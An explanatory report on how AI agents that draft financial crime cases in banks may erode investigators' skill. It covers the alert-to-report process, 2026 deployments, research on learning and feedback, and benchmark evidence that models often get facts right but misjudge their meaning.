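# Erosion of investigator skill when AI agents draft financial crime cases

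## How banks investigate suspected money laundering, and what agents now write

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as lawful income. Governments require banks to watch for it and report what they find. Banks commonly assign as much as 10 to 15 percent of their staff to checking customers' identities and guarding against laundering, according to McKinsey's *How agentic AI can change the way banks fight financial crime*. FIS, which sells core software to banks, estimates that anti-money-laundering work costs US institutions $35 billion to $40 billion a year. Yet the industry detects only about 2 percent of criminal money flows, according to an Interpol estimate that McKinsey cites.

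Banks have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents, which are programs built on large language models that can query one system after another and write up what they find. A drafting agent here means one that collects evidence across a bank's systems, proposes a decision and writes the account of the case. The junior employee who used to do all that now reads the result and approves it. It is unclear whether anyone can learn to investigate this way, for reasons that depend on how a case moves through a bank.

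### From alert to report

US bank supervisors, in FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, divide the process into five parts: the alert, the management of alerts, the decision whether to report, the filing of the report, and continued monitoring afterwards. (The FFIEC is the council through which the supervisors coordinate their examinations; the BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970, the main US law on the subject.)

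In a hypothetical case, a café's account normally receives a few thousand dollars a week in card payments. Then, over nine days, somebody deposits cash at six different branches, and most of the money goes to a trading company abroad. The bank's monitoring software raises an alert, a warning that a customer's activity may need investigation. Alerts can also come from staff who notice something unusual or from a police inquiry.

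The alert goes to a junior analyst, often called a level 1 analyst, who is the least experienced person in the chain. The analyst compares the payments with what the café's owner once told the bank about the business, looks at earlier alerts and searches for the foreign company. If there is an innocent explanation, such as a new market stall that takes cash and a foreign supplier of coffee machines, the analyst closes the alert and writes a case narrative, the account of what was found, what it means and why the case ended as it did. Otherwise the analyst escalates the alert. A closed alert usually gets no second review unless a quality checker happens to select it, so a wrong closure at this level is the mistake least likely to be discovered.

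US rules do not fully settle how much a bank must explain a decision not to report suspicious activity. FFIEC instructs examiners to check whether a bank has procedures for documenting such decisions. FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that receives the reports, addressed the same point in its 2025 answers to common questions. It added that the answers changed no legal requirement, and KPMG's *FinCEN FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reporting* noted that the examination manual had not yet been updated to reflect them.

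An escalated case goes to a senior investigator, at level 2. According to *AML Alert Investigation Workflow*, a guide from the software vendor Sanction Scanner, the investigator spends two to eight hours reviewing the transaction history, the customer's profile and the other parties to the payments. For the café, the investigator might find that the foreign company shares an address with two others that have both received money from customers with the same pattern of cash deposits. The investigator then records a decision on whether the activity is suspicious. The bank may close the case as a false positive, watch the customer more closely, file a report or end the relationship.

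If the activity looks suspicious, the file goes to the money laundering reporting officer (MLRO) or, in the United States, to the nearest equivalent, the Bank Secrecy Act officer. The officer reads the narrative, decides whether to report, and is personally liable for that decision.

The report is a suspicious activity report, or SAR. Under US rules, as summarised in *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), a bank has 30 calendar days to file after first detecting the activity, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. The form includes details of the subject, the dates and type of activity, and a narrative of who did what, when, where and how. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparation alone take between 25 and 315 minutes. *Co-Investigator AI* adds that investigators often need several hours to write a narrative, and that the quality varies with their experience,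 workload and judgement. Any comparison with an agent's work has to allow for this variation in human-written narratives.

Staff have usually moved up through these posts in the same order as the cases. A junior analyst clears alerts, learns from seniors which escalations were worthwhile, takes on simpler level 2 cases and in time becomes a senior investigator. Some seniors go on to become MLROs or their deputies. Others join partway up from the police, law or audit. This career path is customary, and little has been published on how banks decide whom to promote. But if a bank fills its senior posts mostly by promotion, its senior staff will, some years later, lack whatever its juniors fail to learn now.

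### The same alert with a drafting agent

Naik and colleagues describe one design for a SAR-writing system in enough detail to show how it might handle the café's alert. A first module turns the raw alert into structured summaries of payments, account details and risk signals. A second masks names and other confidential details, because the language model may run on another company's computers. Statistical classifiers compare the warning signs with historical data and rank the kinds of crime that might fit, each with a confidence score. A planning agent uses that ranking to start specialist agents. For the café, these might be one that looks for abnormal payment volume and frequency and one that assesses the countries involved. Another agent searches news reports and sanctions lists for the foreign company.

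The system then restores the real names, a narrative agent combines the findings into a draft that explains its reasoning, and another agent grades the draft against regulatory requirements. The investigator is involved mainly at the end, reviewing the draft and sending back corrections. Naik and colleagues divided the work this way because GPT-4 and Claude 3, models now several generations old, had produced invented details in complicated cases when given a single prompt, and correcting those details took up the time saved.

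A human still makes the decision, but the order of the work has changed. An analyst working by hand forms a view of the café while looking things up and writes the narrative last, whereas one working with an agent reads a finished conclusion first and then chooses whether to look anything up. According to FIS, investigators spend most of their time assembling evidence from disconnected systems before they can begin any analysis, so the change affects most of their working day.

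### Deployments in 2026

FIS announced on 4 May 2026 that it was building a Financial Crimes AI Agent with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. The agent was to gather evidence when a case opened, compare the activity with known laundering patterns and put the riskiest cases before investigators, who would "remain in control of every decision". FIS named BMO and Amalgamated Bank as the first institutions to work with it. Amalgamated Bank (2026) confirmed a few days later that it was a design partner and one of two institutions in the initial pilot. FIS forecast in one part of its announcement that the agent would cut investigations from days to minutes, and in another that it would cut them from hours to minutes.

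On 16 October 2026, Targeted News Service carried an FIS release announcing that the company's "AML Investigations Agent", apparently the same agent under a new name, was commercially available. Any US bank can buy it, including banks that are not otherwise FIS clients, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026).

In May FIS also said it would judge the agent on cost per case, the amount of low-value manual work, and review time. All three would improve if investigators approved drafts faster, whether or not they read them carefully. FIS promised better narratives too, but its list included no measure of reviewers' accuracy.

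FNBO, an Omaha bank that already uses agents, reports a smaller gain than FIS forecast. It says agents halve the time it needs to research alerts about fraud, sanctions violations and money laundering (Crosman, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*, June 2026).

Other suppliers automate more of the junior analyst's job. Bretton AI (2026) sells agents that complete entire level 1 reviews. In February it added a workspace for level 2, where a human leads the investigation and directs an agent to fetch records, carry out research plans and draft the narrative. A bank that bought both would have little level 1 work left for beginners, while its level 2 work would depend on what Bretton AI calls "an experienced investigator's judgment".

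KPMG's *Mind the gaps*, which draws on interviews with 20 compliance leaders at US banks in the first half of 2026, reports that some tools were "auto-populating 50 to 70 percent" of SAR narratives. This could mean that the tools fill in that share of each narrative or that they write that share of all narratives. The difference matters for training because investigators would still write part of every report under the first reading, while some reports would involve no human writing under the second. KPMG also found that summarising tools had cut case preparation from 45 minutes to seconds. These findings rest on managers' accounts of their own tools, and KPMG sells such services.

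KPMG's interviewees were firm that regulators will not let a computer make the final decision on a SAR, so a person will still have to sign off. KPMG describes executives who hope to recover their AI spending by cutting staff, and compliance leaders who would rather have their current staff handle more cases. Both approaches make each reviewer responsible for more cases.

The largest figure in circulation needs the most care because it comes from a supplier. *Nebius CMO says Revolut's AI agents now handle 2 million anti-money-laundering tasks* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a claim by Lindsey Irvine, chief marketing officer of Nebius, that agents at Revolut handle more than 2 million tasks a month. Revolut is a financial technology company with 75 million customers. According to Irvine, its investigations used to involve six points of human contact, and a team of agents now does the work "with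 one human in the loop". Nebius supplies the computing for those agents and presented the conference session where Irvine made the claim on 7 December 2026. Revolut replied to the magazine's inquiry but gave no statement.

The claim is about tasks, and a single investigation may contain many of them. "One human" cannot mean one employee, who would have to clear more than three tasks every second while working eight hours a day, 21 days a month. It more likely means that each investigation now goes through one human instead of six. That would still be a large change, because it removes five chances for someone to notice a mistake. In November 2026, a Milan court placed Revolut's Italian operations under judicial administration for a year, citing serious deficiencies in its anti-money-laundering controls. Lichtenberg reports no link between that order and the agents.

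McKinsey describes a model that banks could move to, in which groups of agents work cases from alert to closure and each human supervises 20 or more agents. People step in by hand only for the hardest exceptions, typically under 15 to 20 percent of the total, and checks cover a sample of the agents' output. McKinsey bases this on its own experience with clients, and most banks are probably some way from working like this. In an undated survey by Chartis Research, more than half of respondents said their firms either made no use of AI in regulatory reporting and case management or used it only ad hoc. One risk officer in the survey described drafting SARs as the next phase. These findings may already be out of date, because an agent is now on general sale to US banks.

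### Losing a skill and never gaining it

Deskilling is the loss of a skill through lack of use. It threatens today's senior investigators, who learned to work cases by hand. A senior investigator who spends three years approving drafts may get worse at following money through a set of accounts, but they at least had the skill and may notice that it has faded.

Never-skilling is the failure to learn a skill because a tool did the work that would have taught it. It threatens today's junior analysts, who will be the senior investigators some years from now. A junior analyst who has only ever reviewed drafts has no earlier standard to compare with, and the analyst and the manager may not notice a problem as long as the drafts are good.

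The delay makes never-skilling hard to spot. Suppose a bank brings in agents in 2026 and juniors there take about six years to reach senior posts. Until about 2032, most of the people handling escalated cases will have learned to investigate by hand, and they will catch many of the errors that juniors let through. The bank's results could look sound until then. After that, the juniors who missed those errors would be handling the escalated cases.

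Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. It can affect reviewers of any ability, because even a senior investigator who could find the flaw in a narrative may not look for it. Better training alone would not cure this, and warning reviewers to be more careful would do little for those who cannot recognise a flaw.

This erosion of skill is not inevitable. Much of what agents take over is drudgery, such as logging in to one system after another and copying data into a file. If that work taught juniors nothing, a junior freed from it could see more cases in a year and might learn faster than any earlier generation did. Suppliers and consultancies generally assume something like this when they write about freeing experts for judgement. Yet McKinsey's own model relies on analysts with deep knowledge of the field to instruct the agents and review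 their output, and the training it recommends is in how to coach and prompt agents.

The open questions are whether junior analysts who review an agent's drafts still learn to judge a case, and whether human review weakens as the people who learned by drafting cases themselves retire or move on. Most of the evidence on both comes from other professions.

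## Which steps of an investigation teach judgement

Suppose a phone repair shop normally deposits about £6,000 in cash a month at a British bank. Its deposits then rise to £41,000, and the money leaves within two days for three payees the shop has never paid before. The bank's software raises an alert. A junior analyst working without an AI agent has to frame the question, choose records, think of rival explanations, discard the ones that fail, decide, and write up the case. These steps overlap, and the analyst often has to return to earlier ones.

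### The phone shop worked by hand

The alert comes with a label such as "rapid movement of funds", and the analyst has to work out what needs explaining. The software has already detected that the cash has gone up, so the analyst asks whether the shop could have earned another £35,000 in a month. At £70 each, that would take 500 more repairs, or about 20 more every working day. At 45 minutes each, they would add 15 hours of work a day, and the account-opening notes mention only the owner and one assistant. The analyst also asks why a shop doing so well would send its takings straight out again. Framing these questions gives the analyst practice in working out what a business would have to do to produce a given figure.

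The analyst next chooses which records to read. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (2026), which describes this stage in order to automate it, lists the alert details, the customer's industry, signs of who owns the business, account-opening notes and earlier alerts. An analyst has no time to read everything the bank holds, so the choice depends on which records would look different if the shop were busier. In that case card takings should have risen with the cash, and so should spending on screens and batteries, but the owner's passport would look the same. Choosing well takes some knowledge of how small shops run, and analysts probably learn part of it by wasting time on the wrong records.

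The analyst also needs more than one explanation to test. The owner may have started selling second-hand phones for cash, and the new payees could be the traders who supply them. That would explain both the deposits and how quickly the money leaves. The owner may instead have opened a second shop and be depositing the takings from both, or somebody else's cash may be going through the account. An analyst who considers only one explanation may escalate a legitimate case or close one that involves crime. Nothing on the screen prompts this step, so it depends on what the analyst can imagine.

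The analyst can use the records to drop some of these explanations. Card takings have stayed at about £9,000 a month and spending on parts is flat, so the money almost certainly did not come from repairs. No rent is going to a second landlord. The second-hand trade is harder to dismiss because the outgoing payments carry the reference "stock", but the customer types that reference, so it is weak evidence. Two of the payees are private individuals, and the third is a cleaning company that is five weeks old. Working through these records teaches the analyst to ask who controls a piece of evidence and to give up an explanation that had seemed plausible.

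The analyst can now close the alert, keep watching the account or escalate. The analyst has good grounds for suspicion, which is enough to escalate, although nothing proves a crime and the two individuals might buy and sell phones from home. Escalating means committing to a view that a senior investigator may reject.

Finally, the analyst has to write a narrative that will persuade someone who has not seen the records. While writing that the shop could not have earned this money from repairs, the analyst notices that the comparison covers only the past few months, so a jump in trade that happens every year could explain the money. Last year's figures show no such jump, but the analyst found the gap in the argument only by trying to write the sentence.

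### The same case as a finished draft

By the time the analyst opens the phone shop's file, a system like the one Naik and colleagues describe has defined the question, chosen the records and selected an explanation. Suppose its draft recommends closing the alert because the shop has started selling second-hand phones and is paying its suppliers for stock. The analyst still has to decide whether to accept that explanation, but is now editing a draft instead of writing one.

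A careful reviewer could do much more than that, such as looking up the card takings. But the reviewer would first have to think of doing so with a reasonable explanation already on the screen, which may be harder than it sounds. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes how people estimate the average price of a German car after being asked whether it is above or below some figure. Kahneman and Klein would expect people who start from $100,000 to give answers about $35,000 higher than people who start from $30,000, and people affected in this way confidently deny that the starting figure influenced them. A case narrative is very different from a car price, so this is only a hint that a draft's conclusion could pull a reviewer towards it.

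Whether junior investigators lose the early steps depends partly on how a bank sets up the work. An investigator can also tell Naik and colleagues' planning agent which specialist agents to run. A bank could therefore have juniors frame the case and choose the lines of enquiry before they see any draft, while the system still retrieves the information.

### Whether doing a case teaches more than checking one

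In *Learning Versus Performance*, Soderstrom and Bjork (2015) distinguish performance from learning, which trainers often confuse. Performance is what people can do during training or just after it. Learning is the lasting change that lets them do it long afterwards or in a different setting. Pan and Bjork (2020) use the term "transfer" for the ability to apply knowledge to situations unlike those in training.

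People and animals can learn a great deal while their performance stays flat. In a 1930 experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork recount, Tolman and Honzik put three groups of rats in a maze every day for 17 days. One group always found food at the end, one never did, and the third found none until day 11. Until then, the third group made as many errors as the group that was never fed. Once the food appeared, its errors fell almost at once to the level of the group that was always fed, so it had been learning the maze during the first ten days.

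Performance can also improve quickly while little of the improvement lasts. People who practise one thing over and over tend to get better fast but remember less later than people who spread their practice out. Baddeley and Longman studied this for the British postal service when its staff had to learn to type postcodes, and found that more widely spaced practice taught the keystrokes more effectively. Bjork (1999) warned that learners can be "fooled by their own performance" during training.

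A junior with a drafting agent may produce good narratives from the first week. Those narratives show performance that includes the agent's contribution, so a manager can't tell from them what the junior would make of the phone shop without the agent. Like the unfed rats, juniors who review drafts may still be learning more than their work shows.

A little evidence suggests that drafts can teach. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) reports on a system that for a month gave three full-time analysts alerts with written explanations. The analysts said the narratives drew their attention to "specific non-financial red flags that we may not typically monitor" and reduced the mental effort of sorting alerts. They lost nothing if that effort was mostly searching for data, but they may have lost some practice if it was thinking up explanations. Comments from three people after a month are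 not enough to tell which it was.

The generation effect is a more direct reason to expect a loss. People remember material they produce themselves better than material they read. The psychologists Norman Slamecka and Peter Graf named the effect in 1978, after experiments in which some people read pairs of words, such as "long" and "short", while others supplied the missing word from its first letter and a rule such as "opposite". Those who supplied the word remembered it better. Similarly, an analyst who thinks of second-hand phones unprompted may think of them sooner next time than one who reads the idea in a draft. But recalling a word is very different from judging a bank account. The effect also applies to whatever a person produces, so an analyst who thinks up a bad explanation may remember it just as well.

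Cline, in *Who Learns to Think Like a Lawyer?*, applies similar reasoning to junior lawyers. An experienced lawyer can see that a memorandum has missed a controlling case because they once made the same mistake and were corrected. Juniors who start as reviewers lack that experience. Cline concludes that, for learning, a competent AI draft is "worse than no draft at all". The paper presents no data, and this conclusion seems too strong, since apprentices have always learned something from reading their seniors' files. Its point about reviewing is more persuasive, and Lisanne Bainbridge made a related one about industrial automation in 1983. Experiments on people who learn with AI tools are a better test of both.

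### How much of the old job was copying

Juniors also have less to lose if much of the old job was drudgery. *The Future of Investigations*, an article in the trade magazine ACAMS Today, describes investigators switching between ten browser tabs, compiling hundreds of screenshots and copying information field by field into Word and Excel. If juniors spend their days this way, the old job probably taught them little judgement.

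The best-known figure from suppliers is that investigators spend only 15 percent of their time investigating. Greenlite, now called Bretton AI, credits it to McKinsey. It probably comes from McKinsey's *The investigator-centered approach to financial crime* (2020), in which banks say that "as much as 85 percent" of their activities in this field are administrative or non-analytical. Greenlite applies the remaining 15 percent to an individual investigator's working hours, but the banks were describing all of financial crime compliance, and 85 percent was their upper estimate.

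Another common figure is that investigators spend 70 percent of their time on preparation. Ferro (2026), a product director at the compliance software company SymphonyAI, gives it without a source in *Direct from ACAMS*. Ferro counts everything "from pulling data to writing narratives" as preparation that comes before any analysis, which assumes that writing involves no judgement. But in the phone shop case, writing led the analyst to discover that a check was missing.

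Genpact's *Freeing high-powered AML analysts from rote tasks*, also from a supplier, divides the work differently. It estimates that analysts spend up to 75 percent of their time collecting data, 15 percent entering it, and 10 percent assessing the risk and writing the report. Other estimates are lower. According to Celent (2018), banks typically said that low-level data tasks took 50 to 65 percent of analysts' time, though some said 80. In a 2016 survey of 203 people by the software company NICE Actimize, 56 percent said that analysts spent at least 30 percent of their time on manual work such as phone calls, emails and data collection.

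These figures measure different things, and most come from firms that sell automation. They still make it likely that fetching and copying information took up a large part of an investigator's day, perhaps more than half.

The suppliers' own numbers strongly support using agents as a training aid, provided analysts still do the thinking themselves. If an analyst really spends 15 percent of the time thinking, removing everything else would let that analyst think through more than six cases in the time one takes now, and six cases should teach more than one. But a drafting agent takes over much of the thinking too. An agent that only fetched records on request, such as a phone shop's card takings, would give juniors more practice than they get now.

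Some learning may also happen during the drudgery. Someone copying out the shop's deposits line by line might notice that they all arrive on Mondays. Repetition itself also has some value. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a 1929 study in which people who kept studying a list of words after they could recall all of it remembered more of it up to 28 days later. Later studies found the same for physical skills, including disassembling and reassembling a machine gun. A junior's hundredth routine alert may therefore help the junior retain a skill they already have. But people in these studies were repeating the skill they were tested on, so an analyst who spends all day copying is mostly getting better at copying.

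### Practice without results

Even the work that involved thinking may have taught less than people assume, because analysts seldom find out whether they were right. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing the failures of experts' intuitions, and Klein their successes. Yet they agreed that skilled intuition needs surroundings regular enough to contain reliable cues, and a chance to learn those cues through long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Larrick and Feiler's *Expertise in Decision Making* likewise describes a consensus that expertise emerges only under particular conditions.

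Nurses in neonatal intensive care can learn sound judgement from experience. Some who had seen many sick babies could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive. Other settings teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to sense which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues but did not wash his hands, so he gave them the disease himself.

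Bank investigators get little feedback on their suspicious activity reports (SARs). US institutions filed more than 4.1 million in 2025, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026). GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found in *Bank Secrecy Act* (2022) that police and other agencies use the reports but mostly do not record the results, so FinCEN cannot give banks comprehensive feedback on which ones were useful. A 2021 law required the Justice Department to supply yearly statistics, including how often the reports contributed to arrests and convictions, but none of the agencies the department asked provided them for its first report.

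Feedback to banks has improved somewhat. GAO found in an earlier report that banks received some feedback on their own filings, but not regularly or broadly. The Justice Department has since carried out both recommendations GAO made in 2022, and its second yearly report contained more statistics. But an analyst could not learn from national statistics what happened to the owner of a phone shop. In late 2025 the consultancy Treliant still described minimal feedback as a long-standing complaint among banks.

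Many reports may produce no result to pass on. McKinsey estimates that nobody acts on 80 to 90 percent of alert-based SARs. An analyst who closes an alert usually hears nothing more about it, whether or not the decision was right, so one who wrongly closed the phone shop's case would be unlikely to learn of the mistake. This evidence is American. British banks may learn more through the Joint Money Laundering Intelligence Taskforce, which McKinsey says brings together more than 40 financial institutions and law enforcement agencies, but a junior analyst's routine alert is unlikely to come up there.

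One experiment suggests that people can learn little from experience under these conditions. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, gave 12 written cases to 80 bank staff with an average of 6.7 years in anti-money-laundering work, and to 75 business postgraduates with none. All the cases came from real proceedings, and half had ended in a conviction for money laundering. Participants said whether each case contained suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction, and how sure they were. The bank staff were right 50.1 percent of the time and the students 51.2 percent, a difference that chance could easily explain. The bank staff were about 69 percent confident on average, and when they were completely certain, they were right about 65 percent of the time.

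The finding is starker when the results are averaged case by case. The bank staff answered yes in about 66 percent of the cases that ended in conviction and about 66 percent of those that did not, so on this test they could not tell the two apart.

However, the test was harsh. A court convicts on proof, but a bank has to report a suspicion, so an investigator could be right to report a customer whom a court later acquits. Participants also worked from a written summary and could not request further records, such as the phone shop's card takings. In that respect, the experiment was more like reviewing a finished narrative than investigating, which is not reassuring for banks that rely on experienced staff to review drafts.

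Investigators' own accounts suggest that they rely on rules when they don't learn the results of their cases. *Rethinking Experts’ Perceptions in Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues, 2024) reports five one-question polls run in LinkedIn groups for people in the field. Of the 490 people who answered the first, 72 percent said that recognising listed warning signs was the most useful way to form a suspicion, and 15 percent chose similarity to past crimes. People with more than 21 years' experience favoured the lists about as much as beginners did. When asked what best showed that their view of a risk was accurate, 47 percent of respondents chose compliance with regulations and 40 percent chose compliance with internal policy. One interviewee was satisfied "when you have ticked all the boxes".

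The respondents were volunteers choosing from short lists of answers, so the percentages are rough. None of the five polls asked how people had learned the job. There is very little direct evidence on that, which is a serious gap given how often both sides of the argument appeal to it.

Writing the reports may not always have taken much judgement. A former criminal investigator for the US tax authority, writing for the law firm Adams and Reese, recalls that many SARs rested largely on cash activity and thresholds. In a report on the phone shop, an investigator could have written only that cash deposits had risen sharply.

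But some feedback arrives long before any trial. The analyst who suspects that the shop is just busier can check the card takings and see within minutes that they have not risen. A senior who sends back an escalation within a week also teaches the analyst something, although it may be the bank's habits more than the truth, and a whole team can share a mistaken belief. Kahneman and Klein think professionals are normally expert in some parts of their work and not in others. Auditors, for example, may be good with accounts receivable but much worse at spotting signs of fraud. Bank investigators may similarly become skilled at testing a customer's story against the records while learning little about who is actually a criminal. Reviewers of an agent's draft also need to be able to test a story against the records.

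### Which tasks to hand over

Kahneman and Klein also give a reason to automate some judgements. When cues are weak and the cases people are looking for are rare, as with loans that will default, statistical methods tend to beat people because they apply the same cues consistently. Alerts seem to fit this description, since McKinsey reports that banks typically act on only one or two in a hundred. But Kahneman and Klein also say an algorithm needs a reliable measure of success and conditions that are unlikely to change. Banks rarely learn the outcome of a report, and launderers may change their methods in response to the controls, as *Fighting Money Laundering with Statistics and Machine Learning* (2022) points out. An algorithm may therefore be useful for deciding which alerts to look at first, but much less reliable for working out what the phone shop's owner is doing.

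Several steps contain both clerical work and judgement, so a bank would have to divide them. The divisions in the table are inferences from the phone shop case and from research on other kinds of learning, not measurements of how much each task teaches.

| Task | Sorting (reasoned, not measured) | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Fetching records the analyst has asked for | Safe to hand over | The analyst has already made the choice that takes skill |
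| Copying, adding up and formatting figures | Mostly safe to hand over | Analysts may notice a few patterns by accident while copying |
| Entering names, dates and account numbers in a report | Safe to hand over | It needs accuracy, and the analyst can check it against the records |
| Framing the question | Forms judgement | It sets the direction of everything that follows |
| Choosing which records to consult | Forms judgement | The analyst soon finds out whether a record was any use |
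| Thinking of rival explanations | Forms judgement | A draft that offers one explanation removes the need to think of others |
| Discarding explanations | Forms judgement | The records give the quickest feedback in the whole case |
| Deciding to close, monitor or escalate | Forms judgement if somebody reports back | Without a reply from a senior or the authorities, the analyst may only grow more confident |
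| Writing the reasoning in the narrative | Forms judgement | Gaps in the argument come to light as the analyst tries to explain it |

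## What a reviewer has to catch in an agent-written case

How much investigative skill a reviewer needs depends on the kinds of mistakes agents make. If they mostly misquote figures or invent payments, a bank could fairly quickly teach a new employee, even one who had never worked a case by hand, to compare each sentence with the records. But if agents get the facts right and draw the wrong conclusion, the reviewer needs the judgement that juniors used to develop by framing cases and testing explanations.

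### How models fail at first-level alerts

The most direct evidence is L1 AML Bench, a benchmark that Bretton AI released in December 2026. *Can AI spot AML red flags?* (Randall, 2026) reports that the company ran 14 leading AI models on 79 first-level alert investigations. To pass a case, a model had to correctly decide whether to escalate it and leave an accurate record that would stand up to scrutiny. Gemini 4 Argon did best, passing 43 percent of cases. Gemini 4 Carbon passed 40 percent, Claude Opus 5.5 37 percent, GPT-6 Astra 34 percent and GPT-6.1 Sol 33 percent.

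Across all the models, 65 percent of attempts reached the same decision as human analysts, but only 28 percent also met the standard for reasoning and documentation. So 37 percent of attempts reached the analysts' decision but fell short on reasoning or documentation. In cases with ten or more counterparties (the people and companies on the other side of the payments), the average pass rate was 13 percent. In 24 of the 79 cases, every model failed, so even a bank that used the best model for each case would have failed 30 percent of them.

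For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions came from errors of judgement rather than errors in the data. Will Lawrence, Bretton AI's chief executive, said that a model could spot the red flags in a case and then misjudge what they meant. Eight of the models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity. The mistake a reviewer has to catch would therefore often be a wrong recommendation to close the case, an error that seldom comes to light later.

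Bretton AI has a commercial interest in these results. Its *AI-native financial crime operations* offers banks a combination of agents and experienced investigators, so poor scores for general models make its own additions look valuable. In February the company had written that AI workflows "excel at automating high-volume, repetitive L1 alert reviews". That claim and the poor scores could both be true if Bretton AI's additions make up the difference, but scores for general models don't show whether they do.

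The answer key may also be wrong, because it consists of human decisions. The bank staff whom Ogbeide and colleagues tested could not tell cases that ended in conviction from those that did not, so some of the models' "wrong" decisions may have been right. *KYBench* (Ahn, Eber and Jagarlamudi, 2026), a test of agents that search the web for bad news about businesses, suggests that senior analysts disagree on about one case in six. If the same is true of alerts, a second senior analyst would match the key only about 83 percent of the time, which makes 65 percent agreement look better. But if the analysts closed 65 percent of the alerts, a program that closed everything would have agreed with them just as often.

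The five leading scores do not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, which the research group Epoch AI ranked about equal at the top of its capabilities index in November 2026. Bretton AI had probably finished its testing before these models came out, and they may well score higher.

### Real evidence given the wrong weight

KYBench found a similar error in a different task. Ahn and colleagues tested 31 configurations of AI agents on 47 real businesses. The agents cited a real source for every false alarm. In 69 percent of false alarms, the agent gave too much weight to marginal evidence, such as an unproven allegation, an old story or the misconduct of someone with only a minor role in the business. Confusion between two companies or people accounted for just 1.5 percent. Ahn and colleagues conclude that human reviewers should focus on "threshold adjudication, not fact-checking". Threshold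 adjudication means deciding whether the evidence is serious enough to act on.

The researchers also ran some agents three times on the same businesses. One agent found the same settled discrimination lawsuit each time it looked at an oilfield services company in Kansas, but it flagged the company once and cleared it twice. The most consistent agent repeated its verdicts 83 percent of the time and the least consistent 71 percent. A reviewer who sees only one draft cannot tell whether another run would have reached the opposite conclusion. A bank could run the agent twice and send any disagreement to a person, although this would miss errors that the agent makes every time.

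The agents in KYBench were too quick to flag, while most of the models in L1 AML Bench were too quick to close. In both tests, they often had the relevant facts but misjudged what those facts meant.

KYBench also contains evidence against relying on human judgement. A language model scored reports without being told whether a person or an agent had written them, and gave the agents an average of 14.6 out of 20 and the human analysts 13.5. The agents scored higher even on judging how serious a finding was. In one case, the human analyst recorded two articles about a fraud conviction as if they reported only allegations. A language model may give higher scores to reports that resemble its own writing, and Taktile, which published the test, supplies software to financial institutions. Searching for bad news is also a narrower job than explaining where money came from. Still, the result is a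 reason to check whether reviewers judge better than the agent.

A reviewer also cannot treat good reasoning in the draft as a sign of a good decision. Sharma (2026), in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection*, gave an agent 60 uncertain cases from a synthetic set of mobile-money transactions. The agent could look up the transaction, the accounts linked to it, similar past cases, and a statistical classifier's score. It was right in 39 cases and the classifier alone in 43, a gap small enough to be chance. But in most of the cases where the two disagreed, the agent had replaced a correct answer with a wrong one, and it gave a coherent rationale every time.

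### What an earlier evaluation could detect

Invented facts were a bigger worry in 2025, and Naik and colleagues designed their SAR-writing system, Co-Investigator AI, partly to prevent them. They evaluated it in two ways.

In one evaluation, six experienced investigators from a financial technology company rated each draft from 1 to 5 for accuracy and for the time it might save. Completeness averaged 3.52 and efficiency 3.06. Naik and colleagues divided these ratings by five and reported that the drafts were 70 percent complete and saved around 61 percent of investigators' time. The 61 percent is based on the investigators' opinions, not on timed work, and a draft with the lowest possible rating would still have scored 20 percent.

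In the other evaluation, software compared the drafts with SARs that investigators had written. It checked dates, amounts and names in the introduction, and a language model scored how closely the rest matched in meaning. In live use, a further agent compares each narrative with the original data and with the specialist agents' findings. This should catch a wrong total or a missing finding. However, if a specialist agent misreads the payments, the narrative will repeat the error and still match that agent's findings.

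Both evaluations judged drafts of reports, so they could not measure how often the system would close a case that deserved a report. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* scores decisions, and it separately counts wrong figures, references to policies that do not exist, and statements the evidence does not support. A reviewer can find all three kinds of error by comparing the draft with its sources, and software can probably do much of that comparison.

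### The phone shop's second branch

In the phone shop case, the agent might produce this draft:

> Monthly cash deposits rose from £6,000 to £41,000. The customer's website announces a second branch, which opened at the start of the month. The customer sent the funds to three new payees. One of these, a cleaning company, has the same director as the customer. The rise in deposits is consistent with the second branch opening. Recommendation: close.

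A junior analyst checks the agent-written case line by line. The bank statements confirm the deposits and the payees, the website announces a second branch, and the company register lists the shop's owner as director of both businesses. Every fact is right and has a source, so the analyst approves the closure.

An analyst who knows how small shops run would have questioned the second branch. The original shop takes £6,000 a month in cash and £9,000 by card. If the new branch had brought in the extra £35,000 in cash, it would have taken almost six times as much cash in its first month as the original shop does. With the same mix of customers, it should also have taken about £52,500 by card. But card takings and spending on parts have not changed, and the account shows no rent paid to a second landlord. None of this is in the draft, so an analyst who checks only what the draft contains will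 miss it.

The new branch also explains only the money coming in. A shop that has just expanded usually needs cash for stock, fittings and wages, yet this one sends out nearly everything it receives within two days. The outgoing payments carry the reference "stock", but one goes to a cleaning company, which would not normally sell phones.

The shared director should have changed how the analyst read that payment, because it means the owner is sending money to a five-week-old company that the owner also controls and describing it as a purchase. Criminals move money between companies this way to make its origin harder to trace. Plenty of honest people own two businesses, and the cleaning company may really clean both shops. The new branch may also use another bank for its card payments and rent. The analyst should still see that the draft leaves too much unexplained and escalate the alert,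 which does not require proving a crime.

A reviewer can check the facts in a draft by comparing each statement with a record. To check the judgement, the reviewer has to ask whether the conclusion would follow even if every statement were true, and what else the records should contain if the conclusion were right. Answering those questions takes some idea of what a normal business looks like and the ability to think of an explanation that is missing from the draft.

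Facts are easier to check partly because the answers are already recorded. Taktile's *Realistic benchmarks for financial AI* includes a test in which agents trace company owners through British and German registers, and a program marks the results. A program could confirm the shared director in the same way, but no register records whether a second branch accounts for £35,000.

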